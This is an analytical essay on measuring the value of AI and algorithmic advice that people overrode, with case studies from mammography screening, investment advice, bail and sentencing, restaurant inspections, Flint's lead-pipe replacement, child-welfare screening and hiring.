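*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women screened in Germany between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists first read each mammogram without a warning from the AI. If they called it normal but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious, the software showed them the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

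Radiologists received the warning in 2,233 screenings and accepted it in 1,077, and 204 of the women in those 1,077 screenings turned out to have breast cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may overstate the warning's benefit, because a second radiologist also reads every mammogram in the German programme and might have caught some of them.

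In the other 1,156 screenings, the radiologists rejected the warning. If cancer was as common in these women as in those whose warnings were accepted (19%), the radiologists missed about 219 cancers. But they presumably rejected the least convincing warnings, so the true number may be far lower. The same problem arises in estimating how unsteady patients would do on an anticoagulant from the results of steady ones. Eisemann and colleagues left the question to a follow-up of two to three years, long enough for many missed cancers to appear.

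A Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD found a similar pattern in mammograms from 2021 and 2022. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, radiologists held a discussion about every mammogram that the AI or either of two readers had flagged, and decided whether to call the woman back for more tests:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women called back | Of those, had cancer |
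|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 4.6% | 22% |
| Only one radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |

The radiologists were less willing to act on the AI's warnings than on each other's, although the AI's warnings were much more likely to be right when they did. This suggests that they trusted each other too much and the AI too little, but the 22% describes only the few women they called back. The researchers point out that the AI may have flagged signs that are harder for a person to see, so the radiologists may have acted only on the clearest ones. Here too, later follow-up is needed to find out how many of the women whose warnings were dismissed had cancer.

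Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by using old mammograms from women whose results they already know. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 13 of those, the reader dismissed a correct warning from the AI. In the other 32, the AI had missed the cancer too. The study shows that readers sometimes reject correct warnings, but it can't show how often this happens in ordinary screening, because the researchers deliberately included an unusually high share of cancers. To judge whether the readers were too dismissive, we would also need to know how many false alarms they rightly rejected.

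The length of follow-up can change the AI's score. Van Winkel and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), suggest that some AI warnings first counted as false alarms may later prove correct. A ledger that closed each case after the first negative examination would record these as the AI's mistakes. Longer follow-up can also credit the AI wrongly. A cancer that appears three years later may not have existed at the time of the warning, or may be in the other breast, so an auditor should check that the cancer is where the AI marked it.

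Finding more cancers also doesn't necessarily mean helping more women. After adjustment, PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. More than half of the increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that sometimes never becomes dangerous, so some women may have had treatment they didn't need.

A more useful measure is the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a mammogram that seemed normal. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) reports this number for MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, the trial covered 105,915 women and found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading by two radiologists. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference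 could be due to chance (p = 0.41). An earlier analysis of the trial found that screening with AI detected about 20% more cancers.

The MASAI trial is good evidence that AI support did not cause screening to miss many more cancers, even though the AI sent some mammograms to one radiologist instead of two. But the trial compared two ways of running a screening programme, so its overall rates don't show whether radiologists were right to reject particular warnings. An auditor would have to link each rejected warning to the woman's later medical records to find that out.

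## What records of financial advice show

Finance looks like the easiest place to keep a shadow ledger. If an investor rejects advice to buy a share, the exchange still publishes its price every day, so anyone can work out what the purchase would have earned. In medicine, by contrast, nobody sees how a patient would have done on a drug that the doctor was advised to prescribe but didn't.

That calculation is nearly right for someone buying ten shares in a large company. It goes wrong for bigger investors, because trading costs money, moves prices and sometimes fails. NYU Stern's *Portfolio Execution* lists three costs on top of the broker's fee: the spread, or gap between buying and selling prices, which can reach 20% of the price of a cheap share; the effect of the investor's own orders, which push the price up when buying and down when selling; and tax.

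### Paper portfolios and real ones

The usual way to measure these losses is to compare two portfolios. The paper portfolio holds everything the investor decided to buy, at the market price at the moment of the decision. The real portfolio holds what the investor managed to buy, at the prices paid. Perold (1988) named the difference in *The Implementation Shortfall*. Leinweber (2002), in *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management*, credits the idea to a 1981 paper by Treynor.

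*Effective Trade Execution* (2012) splits the shortfall into two parts plus fixed costs. For an order to buy X shares, it is

shortfall = Σ xⱼ(pⱼ − P₀) + (X − Σ xⱼ)(P₁ − P₀) + fixed costs

P₀ is the price at the time of the decision, and P₁ is the price at the end of the period. The investor buys xⱼ shares at price pⱼ in purchase j. The first term is the cost of the trades made, and the second is the cost of the trades missed.

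Suppose an AI adviser recommends buying 1,000 shares at $50. The trader buys 400 at $50.20 and 200 at $50.60, then stops because the price is rising. A week later the shares are at $53.

| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on paper | 1,000 × $3 | $3,000 |
| Cost of trades made | 400 × $0.20 + 200 × $0.60 | −$200 |
| Cost of trades missed | 400 × $3 | −$1,200 |
| Fees | | −$30 |
| Real gain | | $1,570 |

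A ledger that used the paper figure would give the adviser credit for nearly twice what the investor earned. Most of the difference comes from the 400 shares that the trader never bought, so a report on completed trades would miss it. Leinweber's own data have this limitation. They cover 13,651 share purchases by a large US pension fund in 1991, all of them completed, which made the costs simple to calculate because there were no missed trades to value. (Small orders that everyone expected to be cheap accounted for a disproportionate share of the costs.)

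Missed trades can also save money. If the shares had fallen to $48, the investor would have avoided an $800 loss on the 400 that weren't bought. But savings and missed gains are unlikely to balance over many orders, because a buyer who waits for sellers at a fixed price will tend to get the shares when the price is falling and miss them when it is rising.

*Effective Trade Execution* also describes a version of the formula that separates the cost of delay. If the price had already reached $50.15 when the trader received the advice, $90 of the $200 would be due to the delay. A firm could then tell whether it was losing money because its staff were slow or because the shares were expensive to trade.

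Even this isn't the true cost of following the advice, which Leinweber points out is the difference between the price an investor paid and the price that would have prevailed without the trade. Nobody can observe the price without the trade, and the trader's first 400 shares may have helped push the price up to $50.60. So the ledger has a blank even when a large investor follows the advice, whereas in medicine it has one only when the doctor rejects the advice.

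Analysts also sometimes cannot tell whether a paper order would have been filled. Many exchanges fill orders at the same price in the order they arrived, but the public data may show only the total number of shares waiting. *Same Book, Different Fills* (2026) studies how the same data can fit different results. Suppose a paper order for 100 shares joins a queue behind 900 others, and 300 more join behind it. Trades then use up 800 shares, and other investors cancel orders for 200. The paper order is filled completely if the cancelled orders were ahead of it, but gets nothing if they were behind. An analyst without data on individual orders should report both results as bounds.

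*Same Book, Different Fills* completes a partly filled order by buying the remainder at the end of the period, at the prices then on offer. If too few shares are on offer, it flags the case rather than making up a price, which is a sensible rule for any ledger of trades.

### Value Line's rankings and its fund

The best-known example of the shortfall comes from Value Line, a research firm that runs a mutual fund and ranks about 1,700 US shares from 1 (most likely to beat the market soon) to 5. According to Leinweber, a hypothetical portfolio based on the rankings would have returned 26.2% a year from 1979 to 1991, while the fund actually returned 16.1%. Over twelve years, $10,000 would grow to about $163,000 at the first rate and $60,000 at the second.

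CNN Money (2000) reports that Perold and Robert Salomon, a money manager, examined the rankings at the end of the 1980s because the gap intrigued Salomon. From 1970 to the mid-1990s, the fund matched the top-ranked shares in only two years.

Leinweber attributes the gap to the cost of implementation, and says the fund made the newsletter's recommended trades shortly after publication, so as not to get ahead of subscribers. The delay could have been expensive, since much of the gain after a change in ranking seems to come quickly. The strategy is also costly to carry out. An investor quoted in *Winning Stock Picker's Losing Fund* (Opdyke and Kim, 2004) said it was built largely around shares whose prices and earnings were already rising, which is close to what economists call momentum. Patton and Weller (2018) estimate that implementing momentum strategies costs typical mutual funds 7.2% to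 7.6% a year, enough to remove most of the paper profit between 1970 and 2016. However, about half of that cost arises because mutual funds can't bet on falling prices. A list of shares to buy doesn't require such bets, so the comparable cost might be below 4 points a year, well short of Value Line's 10-point gap.

Another possible explanation is that the fund didn't follow the advice. Opdyke and Kim found this in a later period. Over the five years to December 2003, the rankings gained nearly 76% on paper, while the fund lost 19%. Its managers had bought shares ranked as low as 3, hoping to find future winners before they rose in the rankings. Those purchases overrode the advice, so the cost of trading on the rankings can't explain how they performed.

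A separate company, First Trust, ran a fund that bought only the top-ranked shares and updated its holdings every week. Between June 2003 and September 2004, it gained 12.4%, compared with 3.1% for Value Line's own fund and 11.6% for the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Over those fifteen months, following the rankings earned much more than second-guessing them and slightly more than buying the index, but the period is too short to settle either comparison.

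CBS News reasoned that if anyone could beat the market with Value Line's advice, Value Line could. Value Line's fund returned 17.14% a year over the 15 years to June 1999, while an index fund returned 19.06%. The comparison is a fair way to judge the fund, but it is weak evidence about the rankings unless the managers were following them. To separate the effects of bad advice, trading costs and managers' decisions to override the rankings, an analyst would need the date of each recommendation and a record of what the fund did about it.

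Investors may be able to avoid some of the trading cost. *Smart Rebalancing* finds that making only the trades with the strongest signals can keep much of a strategy's paper return with less trading. If the ledger records how strongly the AI recommended each trade, an analyst can test this policy later.

### An AI that adjusted thirty years of portfolios

*An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) describes a much larger exercise by Ed deHaan, Suzie Noh and Chanseok Lee at Stanford and Miao Liu at Boston College. They trained a model on market data from 1980 to 1990, with 170 variables from public sources, then used it to adjust, on paper, the holdings of about 3,300 US mutual funds between 1990 and 2020.

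Each quarter, the model sorted shares into ten groups by predicted performance. Where it could, it replaced a fund's weaker holdings with similar shares that had better predictions. It sold holdings with especially poor predictions and put the money into an index fund. The adjusted portfolio had to keep the fund's basic features, such as its risk level and the number of shares it held. At the end of the quarter, the researchers recorded the return, reset the portfolio to the fund's actual holdings and started again.

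The managers produced $2.8 million a quarter in returns above their benchmarks. The model's changes would have added another $17.1 million a quarter, and it would have beaten 93% of the managers. The managers' figure comes from their real portfolios, but the model's is hypothetical because nobody placed its trades.

The researchers found the result so surprising that they spent a year looking for mistakes. The trading agents in *Profit Mirage* may have memorized the prices they were supposed to predict, a common problem that seems unlikely here because this model was trained on data from the decade before the test. The researchers could still have introduced some hindsight through their choice of variables and techniques, since they knew which methods had become popular by the 2020s.

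Trading costs matter more, because the model changed roughly half of the holdings every quarter. For a fund worth $1 billion, that means selling about $500 million of shares and buying the same amount. If spreads and price changes cost 0.5% of each trade, the total would be about $5 million a quarter. It would be higher if the model preferred small, thinly traded companies. Company size and trading volume were among the variables it relied on most.

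The quarterly reset makes the estimate easier to interpret but narrows what it covers. Each result shows what a fund would have gained by accepting the model's changes for three months. As with the table of interest-rate advice, adding up 120 quarters doesn't show how a fund would have performed if it had followed the model for thirty years. But the researchers also let the model run its own portfolio with few restrictions, and it performed just as well.

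Noh warns that "much of the advantage would go away" if every investor used the tool. The experiment in effect gave a single team in 1990 a tool that its competitors lacked. An investor who bought a similar tool today would be competing with others who had it too.

### Free advice that few clients followed

Private investors are closer to the easy case, since a client who sells a few thousand euros' worth of shares has almost no effect on the price. In *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?*, Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2012) worked with a large German brokerage that offered free advice to a random group of its customers. The recommendations came from a conventional portfolio optimiser, software designed to spread each client's money more efficiently, and the advisers earned no commission. Scoring the optimiser's advice involves the same problem as scoring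 an AI's.

LeCompte's *Impact of Free, Unbiased Investing Advice*, citing an early version of the paper, reports that 385 of 8,195 clients accepted the offer, or just under 5%. A 2011 article by the researchers in *Forschung Frankfurt* reports that those clients carried out less than 20% of the software's recommendations on average, and that none followed all of them. If the other clients had received similar recommendations and ignored them, clients would have acted on less than 1% of the advice overall.

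Two summaries by the original team differ on how many clients followed the advice. Hackethal and Inderst (2015) show that 220 of about 400 advised clients carried out at least some of it. *Good Financial Advice* reports that most clients didn't follow it at all, and that more than a third went against it by buying shares that weren't recommended and selling ones they had been advised to keep. The two summaries presumably count small or accidental matches differently.

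The researchers could calculate how the recommended portfolios would have done because prices were available for everything in them:

| Portfolio after the offer, to March 2010 | Average return | Standard deviation of returns |
|---|---|---|
| What clients held before the offer | 21.2% | 15.0% |
| What the software recommended | 24.8% | 9.6% |

Both rows give hypothetical results rather than what clients earned. The first assumes that clients kept the same holdings, although clients at this brokerage typically replaced 70% of their portfolios each year. The second assumes that they followed every recommendation. The study observed that clients who took the advice did "not improve their portfolio efficiency by much".

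The difference in risk is more convincing than the difference in returns. Markets were recovering from a crash, and one mix of shares can do better by chance over a few months of recovery. The recommended portfolios were less risky because they spread money more widely, cutting the share of German stocks from 52% to 31%, and that advantage should last. Trading costs probably wouldn't have changed the conclusion. Clients would have had to replace 75% of their holdings on average. If selling and buying each cost 0.5%, the one-time cost would be 0.75% of the portfolio.

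*Good Financial Advice* reports that clients who accepted the offer but ignored the recommendations would have gained even more from following them than the clients who did. In the invented hospital, by contrast, doctors rejected advice for patients it would have harmed. Clients' hidden reasons for refusing can't distort the calculated return, because a share's price doesn't depend on why someone refused to buy it, but they could affect whether the advice suited the client. For example, someone with a lot of German shares at this brokerage may have held foreign ones elsewhere, or faced a tax bill for selling.

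The figures also can't be generalized to everyone, because the clients who accepted were older, wealthier and more financially sophisticated than the rest. Those who most needed advice were least likely to ask for it.

### The same AI with and without a banker

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested whether customers of a German savings bank follow an AI's advice more readily when a banker is involved. The team trained a model on more than a million past personal loans to predict which borrowers would default. Bankers then judged a set of loans before and after seeing the model's risk ratings. The bankers' final recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the model's, a difference that could be due to chance.

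In late 2021, the researchers offered ten of these loans to customers at two branches. For each loan, customers had €100 to invest or keep, and they decided first without advice and then again after seeing it. One group got the AI's advice, another got the advice of "a banker who worked with AI", and a third got the bankers' advice with no mention of AI. The three groups had 130 customers, and the main comparison was between the first two groups and covered 87 of them.

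Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from the banker and the AI than when it came from the AI alone. On the four loans for which both sources gave identical advice, the rates were 79% and 68%. Hiding the AI's role made no significant difference, so the combination itself doesn't seem to have impressed customers. In an online follow-up experiment, Yang and colleagues found signs that a banker's involvement increased people's emotional trust in the advice. A ledger of advice to clients should therefore record who the clients were told it came from.

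This ledger includes the result of both investing and not investing in every case, because the loans had already been repaid or defaulted and a customer's decision couldn't change that. The researchers observed the customers' choices but calculated most of the payoffs, since the bank paid out on only one randomly chosen decision for each of 20 lottery winners.

Yang and colleagues report that payoffs were 44.92% higher with the banker and AI than with the AI alone. This estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of the payoff plus 1, which gives great weight to total losses, so it doesn't show that customers ended up with 45% more money. For example, if each decision leaves a customer with either €100 or nothing, and the banker's involvement reduces the share of total losses from 20% to 12%, the average payoff rises from €80 to €88, or 10%. The same change would appear in the regression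 as an increase of about 45%. Anyone reporting money from a ledger should also give the averages in euros.

The gain also depended on the advice being good. Both sources were right about seven of the ten loans. If the ten loans had been ones the AI judged badly, the customers who trusted it more would have lost more, as Yang and colleagues caution.

### Why regulators restrict hypothetical returns

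Someone who wants to sell a strategy can test hundreds on past prices and advertise the one that did best. Suppose 100 worthless strategies each have an even chance of beating the market in any year. About three of them will beat it five years in a row by chance, and their records will look like evidence of skill.

The marketing rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2020 treats results as hypothetical if no actual portfolio of the adviser achieved them. Such results include those from model portfolios, tests on old data and projections. An adviser who advertises them must have policies designed to ensure that the results are relevant to the intended audience's finances and goals, and must explain the assumptions and risks behind them. The rule makes it hard to advertise hypothetical returns to the general public. It would also apply if an investment adviser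 used its shadow ledger to advertise what clients would have earned by following an AI, because those returns would be hypothetical.

The SEC's 2023 case against Titan, an investment adviser in New York, shows what the rule is meant to prevent. Titan had advertised "annualized" returns of up to 2,700% on a cryptocurrency strategy. The figure assumed that the strategy's returns from its first three weeks would continue for a whole year. A gain of about 21% every three weeks compounds to roughly 2,700% in a year. Titan paid just over $1 million to settle this and other charges, without admitting or denying them.

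Trading with real money removes the guesswork about prices and unfilled orders, but the record can still be too short to show skill. Suppose an adviser beats the market by an average of 4 points a year, with a standard deviation of 8 points from year to year. After T years, the margin of error on the average is about 1.96 × 8 ÷ √T, which takes about 15 years to fall to 4 points. If the true lead is 2 points, the margin takes about 61 years to fall to that level. A few months of live trading is therefore too short for a language model's overall return to show a realistic amount of skill.

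The record also has to account for risk. An adviser who borrows enough to double a client's investment in the market will beat the market in most years when it rises, without knowing anything about shares, and will lose about twice as much when it falls. A short record from a rising market won't include those larger losses.

An analyst can learn faster by scoring each recommendation against similar shares, as long as the recommendations are independent. Fifty recommendations to buy technology companies are closer to one bet than to fifty. Even with this method, the vendor will probably replace the model before the record is long enough to judge the model by.

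## What records of public and business decisions show

Most records of public decisions have selective labels, which means that the decision affects whether the outcome is observed. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, and a restaurant that nobody inspects has no list of violations. Anyone judging the overrides therefore has to estimate the missing outcomes, which isn't necessary for shares, because a share that nobody bought still has a price.

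The tools in this section are old. Most are points formulas or models built from decision trees, and none is a language model. The studies are therefore better evidence of how people override advice than of how good a current AI system's advice would be.

### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm used facts such as age and criminal record to score each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

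A judge might override the algorithm because they disagree about who is risky, or because they agree but want to release more people. To isolate the first kind of disagreement, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

The record has no outcomes for people whom the algorithm would have released but the judge detained. But the court assigned judges more or less at random, so each judge's defendants should be about equally risky on average. Suppose that, among defendants below some cut-off score, 12% of those released get into trouble under judges who release 80%, and 13% do under judges who release 90%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 14%, which is an estimate for everyone below the cut-off, including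 those whom judges detained. The researchers repeated this for a range of cut-offs. Unlike the usual comparison of lenient and strict decision-makers, this method doesn't require all judges to rank defendants in the same order.

The judges' choices raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by an estimated 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The 69% figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

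The overall numbers help explain how judges could do worse than chance. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% got into trouble. Had they released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those they detained would have got into trouble if released. The margin of error on that 9% is roughly 12 points, so the detained group may have been riskier than the released one.

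The method depends heavily on random assignment. Without it, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The assumption most open to doubt is that the line can be extended to a 100% release rate. Some judges released more than 95% of defendants, so the extension is short. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst for the algorithm beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

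Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which removed differences in harshness between the algorithm and the judges. This may explain why these results seem to conflict with the Dane County trial, where the score's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions and would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. An algorithm can rank people well and still have its cut-off in the wrong place, so a ledger should test the ranking and the cut-off separately.

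Judges can also follow advice more or less often for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct hardly changed. How often they followed the algorithm in those weeks would therefore be a poor measure of their trust in it, because the increase reflected fear of the voters.

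### Sentencing when judges have other aims

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. If the score was below a cut-off, the tool recommended a sentence without jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed this recommendation in only 44% of cases.

They then simulated the sentences people would have received if judges had always complied. Everyone below the cut-off avoided incarceration. The tool didn't recommend a particular sentence for people above the cut-off, so the researchers used a model to predict one from the risk score and the state's sentencing guidelines. The simulation gave the same sentence to people with the same score and guideline sentence, whatever their age, race or sex.

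The biggest change was for defendants under 23:

| Change for under-23s, relative to older defendants | After judges began to see the score | If judges had fully complied |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +45% to +53% |

(The paper gives both figures for the last entry.) Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they get higher scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and judges kept doing so after the tool arrived. The simulation also raised the incarceration rate of Black defendants by 3.7 percentage points relative to that of white defendants. That result disappeared when the researchers assumed that some low-risk people would still serve short jail terms.

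None of this required estimating a potential outcome, because a person's sentence under full compliance follows from the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac declined to simulate whether crime would have fallen, because they considered the answer too speculative. They found no robust evidence that introducing the score had reduced reoffending, but they found that incarceration reduced it among people near the cut-off. The leniency towards high-risk young people therefore probably led to some additional crimes.

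The weakest assumption concerns people above the cut-off. The simulation had no recommended sentence for them, so it relied on what judges had typically done with people who had similar scores. A state that automated sentencing might choose something else. In the 2024 journal version, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

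A ledger that scored these decisions only by whether defendants reoffended would record much of the leniency as error. That standard is reasonable for the bail judges, who were legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct, but Virginia's judges could also consider how much blame a 19-year-old deserves.

### Inspectors who kept to their own lists

Restaurant inspectors in a large US city had time for only about 40% of the visits they were supposed to make. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2016 pilot in which the inspectors first listed the restaurants they planned to visit next. The city then combined their choices with the top choices of two algorithms and put them all in random order. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other also used data from Yelp, a review website. The city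 asked inspectors to work down the combined list but let them depart from it.

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Visited |
|---|---|---|
| Only the inspector | 293 | 58% |
| Only the algorithm using past violations | 97 | 29% |
| Only the algorithm that added Yelp data | 108 | 27% |

Inspectors did not visit about seven in ten of the restaurants the algorithms chose, but they also ran out of time to visit four in ten of the restaurants they chose themselves. Counting every unvisited restaurant as an override would therefore exaggerate how much advice they rejected. The 30-point gap between the two rates is a better measure.

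Among the restaurants inspectors visited, those they had chosen themselves averaged 6.8 violation points, with more points given for serious violations. Those the algorithms had chosen averaged about 5 points more. The simple algorithm did about as well as the complicated one, although the pilot was too small to rule out a sizeable difference between them.

The main doubt is about the restaurants that nobody visited. Inspectors may have followed the algorithms only when they already suspected a problem, so the algorithms' other choices could have been much cleaner. Suppose the inspectors' own unvisited choices were like their visited ones. The algorithms' lists would then be no better overall only if the algorithms' unvisited choices averaged less than about 5 points, compared with nearly 12 for their visited ones. That's possible, but the inspectors would have needed very good judgment,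 and Glaeser and colleagues found little sign that they had picked out the algorithms' highest-ranked restaurants.

Past violations may also partly reflect a strict inspector. If that inspector still covers the area, the next visit will seem to confirm the algorithm's prediction even if the restaurant is no dirtier than others.

Inspectors said that they had departed from the list mostly to reduce travel. But a restaurant that the algorithm had chosen and they hadn't yet visited was often closer than the one they went to next. The restaurants they chose also weren't significantly more overdue for inspection. They seem to have relied partly on rules of thumb, such as favouring older businesses. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) say in the published version of the study, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, that inspectors overrode the algorithms partly to serve other aims,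 without improving outcomes.

A city could settle much of this cheaply by inspecting a few of the skipped restaurants, chosen at random, each week. The inspections would still be useful a few days late, because a dirty kitchen will often still be dirty.

### Lead pipes in Flint

In 2014, Flint, Michigan, began drawing its water from a local river without treating it properly, and lead leached into the water from pipes that connect homes to the mains. The city had to replace the lead pipes but didn't know which homes had them. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that predicted which homes did, using each home's age, value and location, along with old city records and other data.

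In 2016 and 2017, crews found a hazardous pipe on 81.2% of their visits to replace one. In 2018 the city hired a new contractor, AECOM, which set the model's recommendations aside, and crews found a hazardous pipe in only 15% of that year's digs. After a lawsuit, the city went back to the model in 2019. The rate then recovered almost to its earlier level, according to Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020) in *Getting the Lead Out*.

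The drop was expensive. The city paid $5,000 to replace a pipe and $3,000 for a dig that found nothing to replace. If r is the share of digs that find a hazardous pipe, each replacement costs

5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1)

This comes to about $5,700 when r is 81.2% and $22,000 when r is 15%.

Comparing the years assumes that the homes left in 2018 were as likely to have lead as those dug up earlier. They weren't, because crews had already visited many of the most likely ones. AECOM's programme manager said in a sworn statement, quoted in Bridge Michigan's *How U-M data nerds helped Flint find homes dangerous lead pipes*, that the city expected fewer lead pipes as work moved into newer areas. But the 2018 records show where crews could have dug instead:

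| Voting precinct | Digs in 2018 | Hazardous pipes the model expected | Hazardous pipes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 417 | 14% | 0% |
| 10 | 346 | 20% | 3% |
| 48 | 318 | 35% | 35% |
| 28 | 58 | 84% | 100% |
| 27 | 6 | 91% | 100% |
| 31 | 0 | 93% | – |

Webb and colleagues helped build the model, so they aren't neutral, but anyone can check these predictions against what the digs found. Plenty of lead remained in areas the contractor largely ignored.

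Even before 2018, the city followed the model only partly. Abernethy and colleagues say that it guided inspections, in which a crew digs a small hole to look at a pipe, more than replacements, where politics and logistics mattered more. They estimated by simulation that following it fully would have raised the success rate of replacement visits from 81.2% to 98%. But the simulation drew on 6,506 homes whose pipes were already known, and officials had picked many of these because they expected to find lead. A second simulation, covering the rest of the city, gave nearly the same result, but the researchers had to use the same 6,506 homes to guess what those pipes were made of.

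Flint then filled in nearly all of the ledger's missing outcomes, which almost never happens. Crews dug at about 31,930 addresses. They replaced lead pipes at 11,600, cut off lead pipes at another 1,380 and found copper at 18,950, according to Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026). The work cost roughly $140 million, and crews removed the last known active lead line on 31 July 2026, according to the State of Michigan's *Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon Mark Milestone, Completed Lead Service Line Replacement in Flint* (2026).

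We can use these totals to estimate how well random digging would have done in 2018. Crews had replaced 4,419 of the eventual 12,980 hazardous pipes by September 2017, which left about 8,600. Around 26,000 addresses still needed a dig, so choosing among them at random would have found lead about a third of the time. The contractor's 15% was less than half of that. The easier early cases can't explain a result so far below chance.

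The researchers were much better at identifying which homes to dig up first than at estimating how many had lead pipes. In late 2016 they estimated that the city would need to replace between 20,600 and 37,100 pipes. AECOM's manager saw no reason to expect more than 18,000, and the final count was no higher than that. The early evidence had come largely from homes where officials expected lead, and 165 of the first 171 digs had found it. Many of Flint's homes were also empty, and the forecast may have included some that the final count left out.

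Abernethy and colleagues projected savings of about $11 million if the city replaced 18,000 pipes and avoided digging up most of the safe ones. Flint ended up checking almost every address, so the model mainly affected the order of the checks. Its main benefit was that some families got rid of their lead pipes sooner, which a calculation of cost per pipe doesn't include.

### Child welfare in Allegheny County

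In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave the staff of its child abuse hotline a risk score to help them decide which reports to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool computes the score from government records, such as earlier reports about the family.

For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they had details from the caller and could look at the family's records.

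This design assumes that the corrected score was a better guide to risk than the faulty one, so it doesn't have to estimate what would have happened to each child. That assumption is plausible on average but may be false for a particular family. The design shows that the workers' overrides weren't arbitrary, but not how many children they protected or whether workers also overrode correct scores that they should have followed.

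Experience may affect how well this safeguard works. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that newer workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool existed. As senior workers leave, the county may lose some of the people most willing to question a wrong score. But senior workers were far more likely to order an investigation at any given score, so some of the difference may reflect caution rather than skill at finding errors.

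The most disputed finding concerns race. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) summarises a study that compared the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. According to the study itself, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points under the tool alone and was 9 points under the workers' actual decisions.

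City Journal's *Big Data Can Save Kids* objects that this is a strange comparison, because the county never uses the tool without a person. The objection is fair if someone cites the study as evidence that introducing the tool made things worse. Rittenhouse (2026) tested whether it did by examining how decisions changed when the county introduced the tool, and found that the tool reduced the gap between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home.

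Both results can be true. Suppose the gap was 12 points before the tool arrived (an invented figure). It could have fallen to 9 points when workers used the tool, but risen to 20 if the county had let the tool decide. The change from 12 to 9 compares workers alone with workers using the tool. The change from 9 to 20 compares workers using the tool with the tool alone, which is the comparison that concerns the tool's critics and that a county would need if it were thinking of cutting its hotline staff.

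Two other objections to the 20-point estimate are stronger. The tool produces a score, so the researchers had to choose a cut-off above which it would order an investigation, and a different cut-off would give a different gap. The estimate also uses the families' existing records, but a tool that had been deciding alone for years would have sent investigators to different families, which would have changed those records.

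A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean the decisions are more accurate. If the children in one group really were in more danger, equal rates of investigation would leave some of them unprotected. If the government's records exaggerate the danger to Black children, the tool would send investigators to families who don't need them. Checking which children the county later removed from their homes isn't enough to settle this, because county staff play a part in those removals and a family that nobody investigates is much less likely to lose a child.

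### Hiring tests and merchants

When companies hire, they don't learn how the rejected applicants would have performed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied firms that tested applicants for service jobs but let managers choose a lower-scoring applicant over a higher-scoring one. They compared managers who often overrode the scores with managers who rarely did. According to a summary by Angelova and colleagues, those who overrode the scores often ended up with worse hires.

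Hoffman and colleagues measured this mainly by how long people stayed in the job. The comparison could be misleading if managers who often overrode the test had harder jobs to fill or weaker applicants. Managers may also have cared about more than length of stay, since a brilliant employee who leaves after a year could be worth more than a mediocre one who stays for three.

A firm can avoid these problems if it is willing to carry out the advice. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could normally override a data-driven tool. Overrides reduced profits overall and on mature and declining products, but increased them on products whose sales were still growing.

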